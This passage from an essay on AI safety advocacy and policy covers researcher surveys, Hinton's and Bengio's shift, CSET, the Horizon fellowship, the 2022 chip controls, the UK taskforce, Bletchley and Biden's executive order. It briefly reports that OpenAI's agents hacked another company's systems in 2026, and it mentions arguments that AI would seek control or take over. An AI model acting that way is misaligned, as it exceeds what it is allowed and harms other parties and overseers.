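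Another team, at University College London, asked "What worries you most about AI?" without suggesting any answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports how 3,718 people replied. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control.

AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at about 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. But both results can be right, because someone may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. If an official asks experts what to worry about, few will bring up extinction unless the official does.

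### Hinton, Bengio and the progress of AI

The two most valuable converts, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came after the period of organised outreach. Both announced in the spring of 2023 that they had become much more worried about AI risk. Both had signed the Puerto Rico letter in 2015, and Bengio had received money from Open Philanthropy, so they had known of the safety network for years without taking up its cause.

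Both men gave the progress of AI as their reason. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and no longer thought so. In other interviews he pointed out that a large language model has far fewer connections than a human brain but holds far more knowledge than any one person, and concluded that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Many copies of a model can also share what each learns, which people cannot do.

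Bengio signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, and that he did so because AI had accelerated unexpectedly. That July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or centuries to perhaps a few years or decades.

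Hobbhahn saw the same influence in his own conversations, which he thought had become much easier over the years because AI systems had become good enough for people to imagine the problems. He said he might also have become a better or more senior speaker. Gates found that researchers who did not expect human-level AI were rarely concerned about its risks.

The arguments may still have made a difference. Faster progress shows that powerful AI may come sooner, but to conclude that it will be dangerous, a person also needs reasons to think that people might lose control of it. In 2023 Hinton warned that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that getting more control helps with almost anything. Safety researchers had been making this point for over a decade, so he did not have to work it out for himself, though he was capable of doing so.

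Even together, the arguments and the progress in AI did not convince everyone. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, signed the same letter in 2015 and watched the same progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction as 10–20%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%.

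Progress in AI therefore probably determined when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, and earlier safety work helped shape what they then said. The survey results suggest a different cause for the mild support among ordinary researchers, because that support grew before the most startling advances. But people's memories of why they changed their minds are unreliable, and years of hearing an argument may prepare someone to be alarmed without their noticing.

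### The price of a milder message

Advocates persuaded more researchers by saying less about extinction, but researchers who accept only the milder message may choose less relevant work. Suppose a frank account of the danger leads 2 researchers in 100 to work directly on alignment, while a milder one leads 10 to work on something called safety. The milder account does more good only if its recruits' work is, on average, more than a fifth as useful as the direct alignment work. A researcher who only relabels an old project as safety adds almost nothing and makes safety research look larger than it is.

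The pilot by Gates and Burns prompted the same worry. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would carry on as before after reading Steinhardt's posts, but would at least learn from Gates's talk on alignment and extinction that the field existed and why. Another hoped the gentler material would make people more receptive to the alarming arguments some months later, but nobody has followed a group of researchers long enough to find out.

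The phrase "less relevant" may also undervalue ordinary academic work. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, by the pseudonymous writer technicalities, estimates that researchers in neighbouring fields contribute to safety on at least the same order of magnitude as effective altruists do. The writer was highly confident that the contribution was notable, but had little confidence in the particular numbers. Hobbhahn also found that academics knew a great deal about robustness and about interpreting neural networks, and that safety researchers sometimes reinvented what was already in the literature.

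This was partly because the safety field had grown up largely outside universities. Its members trained newcomers in their own programmes, took money from a small circle of donors and published on LessWrong and a more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. They published there partly for speed. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and people who expected human-level AI within a few years did not want to wait.

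Safety researchers who worked outside academia gave up scrutiny and standing. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked some of them why they did not publish at mainstream conferences. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Many academics regarded the subject as fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, compared their suspicion to the feeling of meeting someone who wants to recruit you to a religion.

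Saphra now describes safety as an extremely popular subject among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. But the field still had to rely on people outside its own institutions for credibility. Hinton and Bengio were listed first among the signatories of the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023.

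## Placing people in policy before governments were interested, 2018–2022

In 2018 few officials were asking about advanced AI, though they would one day have to decide how seriously to take the researchers' warnings. Open Philanthropy paid to prepare people who could answer officials' questions when they began to ask. It did not try to interest officials sooner because it feared that publicity would bring on premature regulation.

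Governments often ignore an unfamiliar subject for years and then have to make policy on it within weeks. An official with so little time cannot survey the field and will probably call someone they already trust. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are "lying around", and it may also depend on which experts are available. When Open Philanthropy explained its largest policy grant, it predicted that demands for government action on AI would become more frequent if research kept advancing quickly, and that the effects would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. Donors who don't yet know which policies will be right can fund people who may be able to judge them when the time comes.

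### From a grant to a first draft

The route from a donor's money to a government document has roughly five steps:

1. A donor pays for a think tank or a fellowship, because governments hire slowly and pay technical experts much less than companies do.
2. The people it supports gain credentials that officials recognise, such as a post at a well-known university or some training in how Congress works.
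3. They take a temporary or permanent job in a government department, a legislator's office or the White House.
4. They do ordinary work well and earn the trust of colleagues who have no particular interest in AI risk.
5. When AI becomes urgent, those colleagues ask them for a briefing or a first draft, which everyone else then edits.

Donors can pay for a fellow's training and salary, but they cannot control whether colleagues trust the fellow or when a subject becomes urgent. The fellow may spend a year on other work and leave before anyone asks about AI.

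### A think tank for security officials

CSET, the think tank that received Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant, opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He had also published a 2007 article on reducing the risk of human extinction and co-founded a charity that promotes meat grown from cells, so he was comfortable with both intelligence officers and effective altruists. Open Philanthropy privately asked people in defence, intelligence and policy about his reputation.

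Most of his senior colleagues had government backgrounds. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of openly published Chinese science, Dewey Murdick had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy thought security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries. It cited *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, for the view that technological superiority is not the same as security, since it does nothing to prevent accidents. It also worried about arms races, and hoped that well-advised officials would take such dangers more seriously. CSET planned to offer officials practical options in reports and briefings. Its stated goals also included preparing staff and students for key policy roles.

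Many of CSET's publications were about competition with China. In 2020 Ben Buchanan explained AI to security officials as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power. Saif Khan traced the supply chain for advanced chips and showed how much of the manufacturing equipment came from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSET published less on safety, though in 2021 Toner and Tim Rudner wrote a series of short introductions to it for policymakers. Toner also testified in 2019 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her colleague Emily Weinstein testified to the commission at another time and later became CSET's Commerce Department Fellow, according to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein*.

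In March 2021 Matheny moved to the White House. FedScoop reported that he held three posts there at once, covering technology and national security. He had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, and would now help carry out its recommendations. CSET announced that Tarun Chhabra, another of its former fellows, had become senior director for technology and national security.

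Matheny then recruited Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). By December 2024 he was the White House special adviser for AI (transcript of CSIS's *International AI Policy*, 2024).

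Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left, but it gave the think tank another $38.9 million five months after he did. CSET had lost its leader, but someone with its training was now close to the president, which was one of the reasons for funding a think tank.

The move was not unusual for Washington. The Center for a New American Security, an older think tank, listed nine of its experts and alumni and two of its board members who were joining the same administration in January 2021 (CNAS 2021). But CSET was only two years old and had one dominant donor with a particular view of AI.

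### The chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to the chips used to train large AI models. This was the first major decision on AI in which CSET's alumni had senior roles. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, divides the policy into four parts:

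- Sellers needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to send China any chip that performed at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Factories outside China could not make such chips for Chinese designers if they used American software or equipment, as all advanced factories did.
- Chinese factories could not buy American equipment for making advanced chips, including processors with features of about 16 nanometres or smaller.
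- Chinese toolmakers could not buy American components with which to build that equipment themselves.

The government could reach foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The speed of the connection between chips mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, whereas a games console needs only one. The ban applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia designed modified versions for China, the A800 and H800, which it could sell until officials tightened the rules a year later.

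According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had written reports at CSET calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire had led research at the NSCAI, which recommended export controls in its 2021 report. By then all four and Matheny had joined the administration. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis, told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got several departments to cooperate.

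The analysts published their proposals first, took jobs with authority over the subject, and then helped write a policy much like the one they had proposed. That sequence is much better evidence of influence than a think tank's list of its own successes. However, CSET and the NSCAI were not fully independent sources of the idea, since Matheny led CSET and was a member of the NSCAI.

None of the reasons officials gave publicly for the US semiconductor export controls involved losing control of AI. Just Security's *New US Semiconductor Export Controls Signify Dramatic Shift in Tech Relations* quotes the rule's justification, which concerns military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction. A New York Times account, reprinted in the NZ Herald, drew on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and executives. It described intelligence reports that China was using supercomputers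 and AI to develop hypersonic weapons and to attack encrypted American messages. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made an attack on Taiwan seem more plausible. CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) adds human rights to the motives.

The first Trump administration had already supplied the legal method. It restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, found that suppliers could avoid the ban by shipping from other countries, and in 2020 used the foreign direct product rule to stop them. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced machines. Narrower controls had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration banned sales of Intel's best processors to Chinese military laboratories, but the laboratories kept buying them through shell companies. Allen argues that after such failures, a ban on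 sales to the whole country was the only realistic way to keep the chips from China's military.

Washington would probably have tightened its controls on Chinese chipmaking in the early 2020s even without a network of people worried about AI risk. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan, and hawks in both parties wanted more. CSET's alumni more plausibly affected the timing and design of the controls. They had spent two years studying the supply chain, so they could say which machines China was unable to replace, and they were ready to start during the presidential transition. Without them, the White House might have acted later, or restricted more named companies instead of setting a limit based on what AI training requires. Horizon's fellows can have had little influence on the controls, because the first of them were only starting work when Biden approved the plan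 in early 2022.

It is less clear that the policy made AI safer. Open Philanthropy had founded CSET partly because it feared the single-minded pursuit of superiority, yet three weeks before the controls came out Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap reduces the leader's temptation to cut corners, but greater hostility between the teams raises the danger. The controls probably increased both the gap and the hostility. They also showed that a government can decide who gets the hardware for training large models, a power that any later AI treaty would need.

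### Matheny at RAND

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and took over the RAND Corporation the next month. RAND had advised the US armed forces since the 1940s and had far more staff and standing than CSET. It already studied AI, including AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war, but under Matheny catastrophic risks from AI and engineered diseases became a much larger part of its work. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House, joined him there.

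Open Philanthropy followed with $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, both for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported these details that October. The gifts were small compared with RAND's annual income of several hundred million dollars, most of it from government clients. RAND said its strict rules kept funders from influencing its findings. That may well be true of individual studies, but an institution's leader also decides which subjects to study, and money he can spend freely makes it easier to choose new ones.

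### The Horizon fellowship

CSET had trouble finding staff who understood both AI and government. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped recruit its first employees in 2019, found that many technical candidates knew nothing about policy and were risky to hire. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that there were few programmes he could send them to. He designed and ran one himself, which Open Philanthropy funded and hosted on a trial basis until he launched the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate non-profit in 2022.

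In its original call for applicants, Open Philanthropy asked for expertise or a demonstrated interest in AI, biosecurity or a related technology, but did not require policy experience. Applicants submitted a personal statement, a short essay and a note on their motivation, and outside advisers helped assess the candidates. Fellows going to think tanks or federal agencies trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, mostly online, and could keep their jobs during the training. They then had two months to find a host, with coaching and introductions to hiring managers, and had to leave the programme if nobody took them. Fellows going to Congress trained full time for three weeks with a partner organisation. Open Philanthropy listed "drafting legislation" among their likely tasks.

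The grant for the first group was $2,869,940, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including training and administration. *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists every fellow and host. Only five fellows began inside government, three in federal departments or agencies and two in the Senate. The other ten went to think tanks and other non-profits.

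The host organisation chose the fellow and directed the work, and the programme paid the salary. At first the money came from Open Philanthropy's grants to fellows and some hosts. By 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot kept the pay well below what technology companies offered, to avoid attracting people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

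Horizon soon found other donors, including the Lonsdale family's fund, but it still depended on its first. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports more than 50 placements. Every fellow had found a host, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon is evidently good at starting such careers, but some of these people would have found policy work in Washington without it, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

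### Private money and public staff

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows in Congress should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and strict AI licensing might protect large companies from smaller competitors. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint about experts on loan to federal agencies. Cruz's complaint does not fit Buchanan well, since the government paid his salary. Moskovitz said that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

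A second complaint concerns openness. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money. The arrangement was hardly secret, since Good Ventures' website listed the first group's names and hosts. But a senator's staff who met a "Horizon fellow" would not have learned from the title that a donor worried about human extinction had paid for the post.

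Descriptions of the programme's aims also changed over time. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Horizon's later web page left out the phrase about shared interests. Horizon also later told Politico that it pursued no particular policies and did not select for belief in long-term AI risk.

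A donor could influence a fellowship through recruitment without ever giving an instruction. If most applicants hear of the fellowship through effective altruism, the programme can treat them all impartially and still send Congress people with similar concerns. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the movement was about 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32. Nobody has published the same figures for Horizon's fellows. The institute advertised for its 2025 group on LessWrong, in the post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, but by 2026 the Horizon Fellowship was also on a job board at Rutgers, a large public university. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows who had worked for Republicans in congressional offices and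 six who had worked for Democrats.

Horizon's defenders point to a shortage of expertise in government. Founders Pledge says that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go to work there. Older programmes had already shown strong demand in Congress for fellows with technical expertise. In 2019 about 100 offices competed for 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had been sending scientists to Congress since 1973. The following year TechCongress, a newer programme, received seven offers for every fellow it chose. Zwetsloot argued that officials without their own experts would be dependent on company lobbyists, and he hoped that government would eventually hire enough experts to make Horizon unnecessary.

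The precedents are a better justification for privately funded fellows in general than for this donor's role. AAAS is a scientific society whose fellows come from many disciplines, whereas Open Philanthropy backed a programme built around two technologies it considered especially dangerous. Still, offices were free to refuse or ignore a Horizon fellow. The most practical remedy would have been to name the programme's main donor in each fellow's biography.

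### Britain

Britain's safety advocates had less money but were already well placed. Martin Rees, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sat in the House of Lords. In 2017 Cambridge students worked with the centre to set up a parliamentary group on future generations, which gave the centre's researchers a regular audience of MPs and peers. At Bostrom's institute in Oxford, the political scientist Allan Dafoe ran a programme on AI governance that trained young researchers. Toner was affiliated with the programme while she studied Chinese AI in Beijing, before she joined CSET.

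The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank whose founders included the former civil servant Angus Mercer, took on the task of writing for ministers, which academics often do poorly. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof*, by Mercer, Sophie Dannreuther and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. They recommended that the government track progress in AI, keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and bring in technical experts through a scheme like TechCongress.

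That September the government published its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan mostly about investment, skills and growth. In one passage it said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously and promised to assess such risks across departments. Few governments had said anything similar. The vocabulary came from the safety field, so someone who knew that field probably helped with the text, although the strategy credits nobody for the passage.

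The sentence committed ministers to very little. In July 2022 they proposed to regulate AI through existing agencies, without a new law, and to focus on real and identifiable risks instead of "hypothetical" ones. The advisers had got their concern into an official document but had not yet changed the government's plans.

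## How much the network shaped government action in 2023

Fifteen months after British ministers had proposed leaving "hypothetical" risks aside, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech about losing control of a superintelligence, and President Biden ordered companies to report on their largest AI models. People from the safety network were close to both decisions, but they may not have caused them. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that they did:

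- They already held relevant posts, or advised people who did, before the decision.
- They could reach the decision-makers while the decision was open.
- Their ideas appear in the final text.
- No other cause would have been enough to produce the same result.

Appointments, meetings and texts are mostly on record. Most claims of influence are weakest when they weigh rival causes, because that requires guessing what would otherwise have happened.

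### Twenty-two words about extinction

In a one-sentence statement published on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed it by the next day, according to *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023). The signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of the three labs that the safety network had spent the most effort on.

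Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all known the network for years. Hassabis knew it through the Singularity Summit and the Puerto Rico conference, Altman through Bostrom's book, and Amodei as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Hinton and Bengio, whose names came first on the list of signatories, had also signed the Puerto Rico letter.

In 2015 the organisers won broad support by leaving out the danger. They won it again in 2023 with a statement that mentioned the danger but little else. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so people could sign it whatever laws they supported, even if they supported none.

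A sceptic could attribute the signatures to commercial interest. In Schreckinger (2023), *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Brendan Bordelon, who investigated the network for Politico, said one easy explanation was that talk of civilisation ending distracts officials from privacy, bias and copyright, where new rules could soon hurt AI companies. But he did not think the motives had to be either altruistic or commercial, and he reported that even critics thought most of these people were true believers.

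The private record supports him. Altman told Musk in 2015 that humanity probably could not be stopped from developing AI, when he had no product to promote or regulator to distract. Hinton had just left Google when he signed. The release of ChatGPT explains why so many people were ready to sign that spring, but somebody still had to write the sentence and know whom to ask. It is hard to imagine the statement getting these signatures without the network.

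### Ten weeks in Britain

In a white paper published in late March 2023, the British government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. In April it set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. At first the taskforce was meant largely to build up British capability.

On May 24 Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss safety measures, as Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023) records. The government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed such a threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

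The extinction statement came out six days after the meeting. Hayward still called the government "keenly light touch" on May 31, but a week later, only ten weeks after the white paper, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

The chief executives got their meeting with Sunak because they ran important companies, and they would have got it even if nobody had founded the Singularity Institute. The network had indirect access to him through the founders of all three labs. Its arguments had reached them over two decades, and they could repeat those arguments to a prime minister who would never have read them on LessWrong. If people with Yann LeCun's opinions had run the leading labs, Sunak would have heard something very different.

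In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for companies to slow the race to "God-like AI", so Sunak almost certainly knew his priorities when he appointed him. Hogarth had also invested in Anthropic, and he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models.

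### Who went to work for the taskforce

Hogarth recalled in a post for the AI Safety Institute that he found just one AI researcher in the science and technology department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state. Britain had outside advisers on AI risk, but hardly anyone inside the department who could write a testing programme. The government had to hire quickly, and most of the people who had studied dangerous abilities in advanced AI already knew one another.

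| Person | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Investor and writer on AI |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Head of Sunak's domestic private office; earlier, Covid strategy |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board; Sunak's joint representative for the summit | Co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford machine learning professor |
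| David Krueger | Adviser on the research programme | Cambridge professor who worked on alignment |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Montreal AI pioneer; past recipient of Open Philanthropy money |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Former head of alignment at OpenAI; past adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, after the summit | Safety researcher at OpenAI and then DeepMind |
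| Chris Summerfield | Research director, after the summit | Oxford neuroscientist who had worked at DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, after the summit | AI governance at Oxford and then OpenAI |

Computer Weekly reported that Ilott had moved to the taskforce from Sunak's office, which gave it more direct access to the prime minister than any think tank could have had. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the other four members of the advisory board as three senior national security officials and a leading doctor. The taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, had founded ARC Evals' parent organisation.

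Hogarth measured progress by his team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 50 after 11 weeks to 150 by the end of October, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). This measure counts ten people with five years each the same as fifty people with one, so it is a poor guide to what the team could do. Headcount is easier to interpret, and by the spring of 2024 the team had more than 30 technical researchers, unusually many for a government.

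Critics thought the safety network had taken over. Laurie Clarke's September 2023 investigation for Politico was headlined *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) blamed billionaires' money for making fringe beliefs respectable and said "the weirdos have captured Westminster". The critics were close to right about the technical side, but the director came from Sunak's own office, and intelligence and security officials had more seats on the board than alignment researchers did. Sunak had also appointed the chair himself and could have chosen someone who cared mainly about start-ups.

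### What 28 countries signed

Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). In a speech at the Royal Society on October 26, he spoke of "losing control of AI completely" and of possible extinction (Heale, 2023, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*). He announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. He also said people need not lose sleep over the danger and Britain would not rush to regulate.

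The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Sunak's wording had survived the negotiations, and the declaration included "alignment", a term from a small research community.

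The Bletchley Declaration did not use the word "extinction". It was also not binding, which made it easier to sign. Several leading companies separately agreed to let governments test new models, but those commitments had no legal force either.

The text test clearly points to the network's influence here, because few diplomats would have written about alignment in 2023 unless someone had taught them the word. Sunak had ample reasons of his own to hold a summit, which counts against the network's importance. He wanted Britain to matter in technology after it left the European Union, and London was home to DeepMind. But a summit about investment, jobs or medical research would have suited those reasons equally well. Inviting China despite some allies' objections also fits a fear of shared catastrophe better than a plan to promote British business.

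### RAND's part in the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order covered far more than catastrophic risk, which appears mainly in Section 4, on safety and security. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists competition, privacy and discrimination among the order's subjects in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

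In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. The most detailed account of that reporting available in an official document is a hostile letter from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, in September 2024 to demand an explanation of RAND's role. Citing Politico, he said that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4. Matheny had told colleagues about the help days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesman later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny himself did not help write the order.

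These versions are compatible, since a recommendation may take the form of draft text, but they give different impressions of RAND's role. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) says RAND helped draft the final documents. The Daily Beast corrected its story on this point and now says RAND helped "consult and guide" the order.

Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, only 41 days before the signing. The White House had been working on the order since at least July, so the testimony can't have been the source of most of it. Alstott may have recommended in public what he had already suggested in private, or what he knew officials were likely to accept. The match shows that he and the drafters agreed, but it doesn't establish the influence Cruz wanted to show.

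People from the network also worked inside government. Ben Buchanan was advising the White House on AI, and Matheny and Alstott had left the White House for RAND in 2022. Bordelon told Schreckinger that such moves were not especially unusual, and that he was more concerned about a movement with links to the leading AI companies. Some RAND employees raised the same concern in a meeting, and Bordelon obtained a recording.

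The network's failure to get licensing for advanced AI is the best evidence of its limits. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Alstott had circulated a plan that April for Congress to require such licences. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final. Matheny recommended licensing publicly, before a House committee and in *The Washington Post*. Biden's order required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission.

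### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Biden's advisers needed a way for Section 4 to identify powerful models before anyone knew what they could do, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

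An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 33 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 500 billion × 33 trillion operations, or about 10^26. On 25,000 of the best chips available in 2023, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training would take almost four months.

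Outside estimates put GPT-4's training computation at about a fifth of the threshold. The rule was meant for the next generation of models and probably didn't apply to any finished model when Biden signed it. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training a model, and few small firms could afford enough to reach the threshold.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, responded to critics who said that licensing would protect large companies from competition. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources, not start-ups. Politico quoted experts who disagreed. Both sides have a case, because the rules would not burden a start-up with less advanced models at first, but would if it tried to catch up with the leaders.

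The threshold's larger weakness is that developers learn to reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, far below a fixed threshold. The order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly.

The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it before Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A RAND paper had warned the previous spring that a new president could do this, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

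State lawmakers continued to use the order's threshold after the order ended. California's legislature included the 10^26 figure in a 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed partly because he thought smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The following year he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The threshold only helps determine which developers the law covers, so an accident involving a covered developer can still fall outside it. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents hacked another company's systems in 2026.

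On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the order's original definition, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models.

The news alarmed some people who had hoped to base an international agreement on monitoring large computing centres. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, backslashN called it really bad news for such plans and noted that the figure included the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest might still have used more. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in those models, a threshold near 10^26 could remain useful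 for a while.

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Labs would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike the 2023 threshold, loss reflects better methods as well as more computation. But it doesn't capture what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

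### An American institute and a disputed appointment

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a respected agency that had always been short of money. The institute's first director and first chief technology officer did not owe their careers to the safety network. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House economic staff and had worked on the executive order. The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST.

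Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety caused the most trouble. In March 2024, before it was official, VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees objected to his beliefs and to the speed of the hiring. The Daily Beast called this a mutiny and wrote that he considered the chance of AI wiping out humanity a coin flip. This differed a little from the estimates he had published a year earlier, which were 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity ruining its future in some way soon after building powerful AI.

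He was also one of the best-qualified people for the job, because he had helped invent the standard method for training chatbots to follow people's preferences. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confirmed him that April.

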